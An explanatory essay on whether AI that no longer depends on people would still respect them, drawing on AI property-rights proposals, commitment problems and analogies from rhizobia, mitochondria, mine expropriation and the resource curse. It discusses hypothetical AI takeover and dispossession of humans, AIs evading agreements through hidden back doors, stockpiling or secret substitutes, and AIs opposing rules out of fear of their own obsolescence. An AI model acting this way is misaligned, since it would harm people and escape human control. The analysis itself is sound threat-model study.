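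AIs might also stop needing law. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that a single AI might come to control the world, or that several might merge or build one successor to pursue all their goals. Assadi agrees that a single dominant AI would not need property law. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in software, which could produce such an AI, at 5 to 10%. AIs that do need law could still leave people out of it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Hall's argument that a community of AIs trading with one another could improve rapidly together and leave humans behind.

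In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi also discusses retirement for AIs. Newer models may overtake each AI, just as AI overtakes people. An AI that expects to be obsolete soon has reason to oppose any rule that lets the strong take from the obsolete. That reason is weaker if the AI can pass its goals on to its successor.

People could also lose their property legally. A reader of a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. They could buy it all if they were good enough at persuading people to sell. Most American states let children cancel contracts because children make foolish bargains. People dealing with a much cleverer AI might need similar protection, and AIs would have to agree to a rule that cost them money.

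Hanson's plan seems most plausible if there are many AIs, none dominant, that acquired their property gradually under human law. It at least addresses the right problem, because it doesn't require people to be useful.

### Promises made while AI still needs people

People are in the best position to ask for such protection while AI still depends on them. Suppose the AI will need the technicians for another ten years, and their work is worth 50 a year to it. In return, it could promise them pensions for life, but once the robots are running it would save money by stopping the payments. This is a commitment problem. Even an AI that sincerely meant to pay would have trouble proving it, because one that meant to cheat would make the same promise.

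Current law makes these deals even harder. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI can't make an enforceable contract, and that its owner may take whatever it earns or delete it. So an AI has little reason to trust people's promises either.

The technicians could ask for payment before the robots arrive. Land and money would be poor payment, since a stronger AI could take them back. Cures for diseases would be better, because an AI can't take back a cure that people know how to make. If the AI paid everything at once, the technicians might stop work, so the AI would have reason to pay in instalments. If the payments kept pace with the work, neither side would have to trust the other for long. But after the last payment, people would have to live on what they had received and whatever else they owned.

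An outside enforcer could also hold an agreement together. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", AIs that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. He warns that one side could hide a back door in the design, and that a less sophisticated side might be unable to inspect it. People would be the less sophisticated side in a treaty with advanced AI.

The AI could also let people change its goals while it still needed them, so that it would later want to keep the agreement. This would solve the problem if people could check the result. But neural networks are opaque even to themselves, as Assadi notes, so neither side could be sure the change had worked.

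In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson prefers an ongoing incentive, with older generations contracting to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be much easier and safer than trying to prove that every future AI will have good values. If people owned enough, they could pay each new generation of AI to protect them. The AI would then have a reason to keep its promise every year, but only as long as it couldn't take the money without protecting them.

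People can make their own intentions more believable. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs rights early, before they are dangerous. People could make such weak AIs work for nothing, so letting them keep their earnings means giving up money, which is evidence that people mean to cooperate. AIs need that evidence because, even in Salib and Goldstein's best case, peace and mutual attack are both stable, and each side wants to attack if it expects the other to. Early rights would reduce an AI's fear of people, but they wouldn't stop it from breaking its word later for profit.

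### Who might be watching

An AI that had nothing more to gain from people might still care how others judged its treatment of them. Chakrabarti suggests that respecting human property could show future partners that an AI can be trusted. Those partners might include other AIs, or aliens who had detected decades of radio signals from Earth and would notice if the senders disappeared.

Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI can be trusted if the AI gives up little by behaving well. Suppose an AI gives up 1 unit of resources by sparing humanity, and there is a 1% chance that some powerful observer will reward it with 1,000. The expected reward is 10, so even an untrustworthy AI would spare people, and the observer would learn almost nothing from it. People would still be protected for as long as the AI thought someone might be watching, because killing them would reveal that it was untrustworthy.

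But observers might care only about how an AI treats its equals. A company deciding whether to trust a supplier asks how it treats its other customers and seldom asks how it treats animals. If observers did care about people, the AI might still satisfy them by keeping a few thousand comfortable humans on display. The observers might also have dispossessed their own creators and think no worse of the AI for doing the same.

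Chakrabarti adds that an AI might one day fear its own creations. If it sent an AI to a star ten light years away, a report of trouble would take ten years to arrive and the reply another ten. By then the distant AI might have developed goals of its own. An AI that spared its creators would help establish a norm that also protected it from its own creations.

It is hard to explain why the distant AI would follow the norm. If its maker can reliably build in respect for creators, it can do so without sparing humans. If it can't, the distant AI will decide for itself, and humans' survival on Earth may not influence it much. The argument works only if AIs learn how to treat their makers partly from example, as people sometimes do, which is possible but a weak basis for human survival.

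### Keeping some steps in human hands

People could instead try to keep AI dependent on them by agreeing never to automate some essential step, such as servicing the machines that make chips. In the table, this would hold s at 1 and keep the threshold at 0.44. If the rule had no expiry date, there would also be no last year from which cooperation unravels.

Similarly, Salib and Goldstein consider forbidding AIs from getting better at particular tasks that people still do more efficiently. They accept that this would limit what people could gain from trade with AI.

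Every country that could build the whole supply chain would have to agree, along with its AI companies, chipmakers and robot makers. A single exception could defeat the agreement, since an AI that became self-sufficient in one country wouldn't need workers anywhere else. If five countries each had an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement for ten years, the chance that all five kept it would be 59%.

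Each company would be tempted to leave the agreement, because the rule slows growth. If the rule held a company to 25% a year while a rival of the same initial size grew at 30% without it, the rival would be 48% larger after ten years. Employers would also want to escape the bargaining power of workers who can stop production, as Samsung may be trying to do with its plan for plants without staff.

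A company or an AI could get round the rule by stockpiling parts, developing a substitute in secret, or finding a method that doesn't need the protected step. It could also let people keep their jobs in name only. An operator who no longer understood what a button did could still press it, so a rule that required only a human signature would be almost useless.

A better choice would be work that has to be done often, can't be stored and takes skilled people in many countries. This would make stockpiling harder and stop the AI from getting by with a few captured workers. It would also make the rule more expensive to follow, and so more tempting to break. Inspectors could look for unexplained robot factories or falling staff numbers, but they would have to find these signs before the replacement for human workers was working.

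Even a rule that everybody kept might protect only the workers it covered, unless those workers insisted on safety for everyone else too. Deliberately keeping AI dependent on humans might be worthwhile for ten or twenty years, while people looked for something more durable. As a permanent arrangement, it requires every government to keep refusing an advantage, and it gives every capable AI a reason to look for ways to end its dependence.

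### An AI that cares about people

None of this would be necessary if the AI wanted people to live well. Suppose it does as well alone as with the technicians, so c and s are both 6, and it could get 10 in the first year by robbing them. If their suffering matters to it as much as losing 1 a year, robbing them is worth 9 in the first year and 5 in each later year, and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.75. If their suffering matters to it as much as losing more than 4 a year, robbing them is worth less than 6 even in the first year, so the AI will leave them alone however impatient it is.

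Such an AI would leave the technicians in peace even if they were old, ill or bad at their jobs. Its care would also protect the rest of humanity if it extended to everyone. That care could be quite weak if people asked for little, since an AI willing to give up a billionth of the Sun's light could leave them all the sunlight they have now.

Getting an AI to care in the right way is difficult. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a machine built to satisfy as many human preferences as possible, which might alter people's brains to make them want whatever was easiest to provide. They also cite Yudkowsky's warning that leaving out one value could ruin the result. An AI that cared about pleasure but not novelty might fill a solar system with minds that had the same perfect experience over and over. Both machines would care about people in some sense, and an AI that didn't care at all might do less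 harm.

This is partly why Hanson prefers law. But a reader of *Prefer Law to Values* replied that if engineers can make robots value obeying the law, they can give them other values too. The reply is fair if Hanson is relying on robots built to be law-abiding, but it has less force if the robots obey because they own property and fear losing it, which requires only self-interest. The two approaches also fail in different circumstances. A legal order among AIs could collapse if one of them became dominant, but a dominant AI that cared about people would not need one to restrain it.

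Assadi thinks giving AIs property rights would encourage companies to work on the problem of values. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover the cost of training one only if the AI chose to hand back some of its earnings, so companies would try to build AIs that wanted to. That would be a real incentive, but it rewards loyalty to the company, and an AI could repay its makers in full without caring about anyone else.

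## Partnerships in nature and history after one side stopped needing the other

No AI has yet stopped depending on people, so nobody can observe how one would treat them afterwards. But plants and governments have often stopped needing a partner, and biologists and political scientists have recorded what happened next.

### Clover with a new source of nitrogen

Clover needs nitrogen but can't take it from the air. Soil bacteria called rhizobia live in small swellings, or nodules, on the roots of clover and other legumes, where they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In return, the plant feeds them carbon compounds that it makes using sunlight. Biologists call a relationship like this, in which both species benefit, a mutualism.

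Fertiliser gives clover a source of nitrogen other than rhizobia, the bacteria that live in its roots. At the Kellogg Biological Station in Michigan, researchers have fertilised six plots of land since 1989 and left six neighbouring plots alone. After 22 years, Weese, Heath and colleagues tested whether the rhizobia had changed, by growing clover with strains from both sets of plots (*Long-term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less-cooperative mutualists*, 2015). Clover grown with strains from the fertilised plots produced 17 to 30% less biomass than clover grown with strains from the unfertilised plots. Both sets of plots contained the same families of rhizobia, according to a press release, *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* (2015), but those in the fertilised plots had evolved to be less useful to the plants.

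The loss looked larger when researchers used whole soil instead of single strains. In July 2022, after 33 years of fertilising, a team took 48 soil samples from the same experiment and added them to pots of clover seedlings that got no other nitrogen. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that plants with soil from the fertilised plots grew 55% less. Clover's main partner was about a third as common in the fertilised soil, and a genetic variant that makes rhizobia poor partners was at least 28 times as common in the nodules. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the loss to each change, though the evidence for the variant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.069).

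Fertiliser gave the clover in the fertilised plots what its bacteria used to supply, much as robots could replace human labour for an AI. The bacteria survived, but over many generations they became less helpful, so the greenhouse plants grown without fertiliser had few good partners. Similarly, if the AI let the power plant's technicians go and its robots failed 20 years later, few people might remember how to run the plant.

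Biologists still don't know exactly why the bacteria changed. GEMS's *Untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* points out that fertiliser also reduces the light reaching the clover and the number of legumes in a plot. Either could have affected the bacteria. Jennifer Lau, one of the researchers, told the LTER Network, which runs long-term ecological experiments, that nobody yet knew whether the bacteria would become cooperative again if the fertiliser stopped.

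The larger difference is that an AI could plan, whereas natural selection doesn't. The bacteria didn't choose to help less, and the plants couldn't foresee a year without fertiliser. An AI could notice that the technicians were losing their skills and pay them to practise. It could also work on replacing its partners while it still needed them, which clover can't do.

### Leaving a partner

*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) lists three ways a mutualism can end: one partner starts to harm the other, switches to a new partner, or gives up the relationship and lives alone. In 2006 the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms compared family trees of species descended from mutualists. They found that shifts to parasitism seemed fairly rare, although theorists had concentrated on them, and that species in many different groups had gone back to living independently.

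Plants also provide evidence about when a break between partners lasts. Most have fungi in their roots that collect nutrients from the soil in exchange for carbon. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate times that seed plants completely lost this partnership. The loss was stable only when the plants had other partners in their roots or had evolved another way to get nutrients, such as catching insects. In terms of the inequality, the loss lasted only when a, the replacement cost, was low enough.

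An AI that no longer needs people might not simply stop dealing with them, as a plant does with a fungus it no longer needs. The plant gains little by destroying the fungus, whereas the AI might still want people's land and energy.

### Partners that merged

Some partners stay together because neither can live alone any more. The cells of animals and plants contain mitochondria, which supply most of their energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of the bacteria's genes have since disappeared or moved into the host cell's DNA. Mitochondria can't survive outside the cell, and almost no complex cell can survive without them.

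In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg used this merger to ask whether people and AI might also become one "evolutionary individual", a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole. They suggest this could happen as AI shapes people's behaviour and thinking and people come to depend on it, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* adds that the outcome would depend on how societies govern AI.

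According to later work by Rainey, which the institute describes in *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on the way they were organised, so heavy use of AI wouldn't be enough. They might do so if families handed down AI systems that shaped how each child developed, and some combinations left more descendants than others.

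A merger of this kind would protect people only if AI also needed them to reproduce, and self-sufficient AI would not. The dependence could be one-sided, with people unable to live without AI. Even mutual dependence might not last. Evolution kept mitochondria and their hosts together partly because neither could redesign itself, but an AI that depended on people could look for a way to restore the abilities it had lost.

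A lasting merger might not leave people free either. Many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy", according to a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft about Rainey and Hochberg's article. The bacteria's descendants, mitochondria, are now in nearly every animal and plant cell. That is a great success by evolutionary standards, but people might not want to survive without their autonomy.

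### The mine that can't be taken home

A foreign mining company has the most power over a government before it starts digging, because the government wants the investment and the company can still spend its money elsewhere. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move the shafts and roads, so the government can raise taxes, change the contract or seize the mine. The economist Raymond Vernon described this "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes it as still the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and governments.

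People who build data centres and robot factories for AI may be in the company's position. Their bargaining power comes from work they haven't done yet, so each data centre or factory they finish reduces it.

Political scientists have counted how often governments seized foreign property. Stephen Kobrin, who built the main database, counted "acts", each covering the forced sale or seizure of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Taking 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka could count as a single act. *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries* (Kennedy, 1992) reports 598 acts in 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1985. The number began to rise by the mid-1960s, was highest in the 1970s and fell sharply from 1980 to 1985. *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* (Hajzler), which covers the years to 2006, shows that it rose again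 from the mid-1990s but stayed below its 1970s level.

Kobrin gave four reasons for the decline. Governments had already taken nearly all the foreign-owned mines and oilfields by 1976. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had become better at regulating foreign companies, so they didn't need to seize them. And governments needed more foreign money after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

The first and third reasons make the falling count less reassuring. A government stops seizing mines once it owns them all, and it has little need to seize them if it can tax away most of their profit. An AI might likewise let people keep legal ownership of their property while making the terms worse each year.

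Kennedy doubts the fourth reason. He found that 28 governments, out of more than 300 that held power in those countries, had carried out 374 of the 598 acts. Most of the 28 had come to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence, and wanted to end their country's dependence on foreigners. Chile's president Salvador Allende seized foreign property across the whole economy, while three other Latin American leaders with similar goals did not. The main difference, Kennedy argues, was that foreign companies dominated Chile's vital copper industry. If he is right, a government that needs foreigners badly may be more likely to turn on them.

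Both effects seem real. Seizures between 1971 and 2006 were rarer during financial crises, when governments were shortest of money, which supports Kobrin. But resentment can build up while a government is too weak to act, and lead to seizures later. An AI might not feel resentment, but it could still see relying on people as a danger and stop as soon as possible.

Many seizures seem to have been driven by politics more than by careful judgment of the national interest. Kennedy writes that the revolutionaries who took foreign companies in Iran in 1979 and 1980 were mainly trying to get rid of the Shah's allies. *Expropriation of foreign direct investments*, an article in the journal Public Choice, also found that governments' political self-interest explained seizures better than costs and benefits to the country. An AI may have no equivalent motives, so the number of seizures is a poor guide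 to how often an AI would take what it could.

### Investors who went back

Some governments seized foreign companies, invited foreign investors back and then seized their property too. Bolivia took over Standard Oil's business in 1937, granted concessions to Gulf Oil after 1964 and seized those in 1969. It later attracted more foreign investors, and took over four foreign-owned oil companies in 2006. *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* (Hajzler, 2011) describes a similar cycle in Venezuela, which nationalised its oil industry in 1976, sold contracts to foreign companies in the 1990s and later seized property again.

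Hajzler argues that investors who went back weren't necessarily being foolish, because a government with a bad record can make up for the risk by selling mineral rights cheaply. In Venezuela, many of the contracts sold in the 1990s gave the state only 1% of revenue. If a company spends $100 million on an oilfield that brings in $40 million a year after running costs, and the state takes half of that, the company needs five years to recover its money. If the state takes only 1%, the company needs about two and a half years, so it can make a profit even if it expects to lose the field after four.

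People could use the same method with AI by asking for most of their payment early. But Bolivia had to offer good terms because it wanted foreign money again. A self-sufficient AI might never need people again, so it might not offer them good terms after the first seizure.

Mines and farms seem especially exposed to seizure. Mining, oil and farming typically accounted for about 40% of seizures but only about 22% of developing countries' output. One explanation Hajzler reviews is that many factories and service companies are worth more under foreign management. A factory may soon fall behind without new designs from its parent company, whereas a mine still contains copper after the engineers have left. So partners who keep supplying something new are safer than those who have already handed over what they had. People's recorded skills are like the mine, because a robot that has learned a task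 from film doesn't need the worker again.

### Governments that live on oil

Most governments depend on taxes, so they need their citizens to work. A government with enough income from oil needs its citizens less. The "resource curse" is the theory that such wealth leaves countries with slower growth, more poverty or worse government than they would otherwise have.

The evidence that natural resource wealth harms a country is mixed. In 1995 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries that relied heavily on exporting natural resources in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. But a country can also look dependent on oil because its other industries have failed. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo avoided part of this problem by following individual countries over long periods, in many cases from before they produced oil. They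 found no general tendency for resource income to lead to dictatorship. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy after the 1970s, once governments had taken the oil industry from foreign companies and kept its profits. If they are right, seizing the industry helped rulers do without their own taxpayers as well as foreign investors.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could have the same effect on governments everywhere. States and companies look after ordinary people, they write, because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. Suppose a government spends $120,000 educating a child, who later pays an extra $5,000 a year in tax for 40 years, or $200,000 in total. If competition from AI cuts the extra tax to $1,000 a year, the government gets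 back only $40,000, and a government interested only in revenue would close the school.

They expect this to be worse than the resource curse for two reasons. Oil runs out, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to prepare for when the country will need its people's work again, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people as soldiers and officials, but AI could replace them too.

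Their own examples show that the source of a government's income doesn't alone determine how it treats people. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is one of the world's richest countries, while nearly three in four people in Congo lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway had elections and working courts long before it found oil, whereas Congo has had decades of war and dictatorship.

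Drago and Laine also quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much to spend on their people by judging what threatens their rule. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he took power in 1970, which gave him a reason to win people over. Part of the gap may instead be due to timing, because Oman was exporting oil by 1967 and Equatorial Guinea's boom began in the 1990s.

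*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument beyond government income. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because all three need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, people could lose influence without any AI rebelling or even planning to take power. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer employed many people could use their wealth to weaken laws that protect the public.

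One could object that people will always want other people in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine respond that parents may want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools. Their argument fits Equatorial Guinea better than Norway, where voters can insist on schools whether or not the schools make money.

A second reply is that people who saw their influence shrinking could vote to tax AI and share the proceeds. Drago and Laine object that a country that did this might fall behind its rivals, which is a problem for a small country but less of one for a group of large countries acting together. They also want AI to stay under the control of ordinary users, which would help people organise and defend their interests. Both proposals assume that AI does what its users want, and they would do little against a self-sufficient AI with its own goals.

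Norway and Oman suggest that people can do well under a government that doesn't need their work, as long as they can still remove or frighten it. The intelligence curse would therefore be most dangerous once AI could also do the work of police and soldiers. Before then, countries with strong institutions have a good chance of avoiding it.

### Where the partnerships lasted

Mutual dependence kept mitochondria and their host cells together for more than a billion years, but self-sufficient AI wouldn't depend on humans. Bolivia went back to foreign investors because it needed them again, and factories were safer from seizure than mines because their owners still had something to offer. Those conditions would help people only while AI expected some further use from them, as the repeated-cooperation condition also implies. Norwegians, by contrast, did well because they controlled their government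 and so didn't have to be useful to it.

People can prepare for this last condition while AI still needs them by keeping control of courts, armed forces and the power to tax, because regaining control later would be much harder. But Norwegians had to control only other Norwegians, and no country has kept control of something that could plan better than all of its citizens. Norway is therefore stronger evidence about AI that obeys a government than about AI that doesn't.

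These cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often partnerships survive, because researchers notice a breakdown more easily than a partnership that continues after the need for it has gone. The study of plants and fungi counted about 25 breakdowns, but nobody knows how many other plants could have managed without their fungi and kept them anyway. The share of partnerships that ended once the plant could do without them would be half if there were 25 such plants, but only 1% if there were 2,475.
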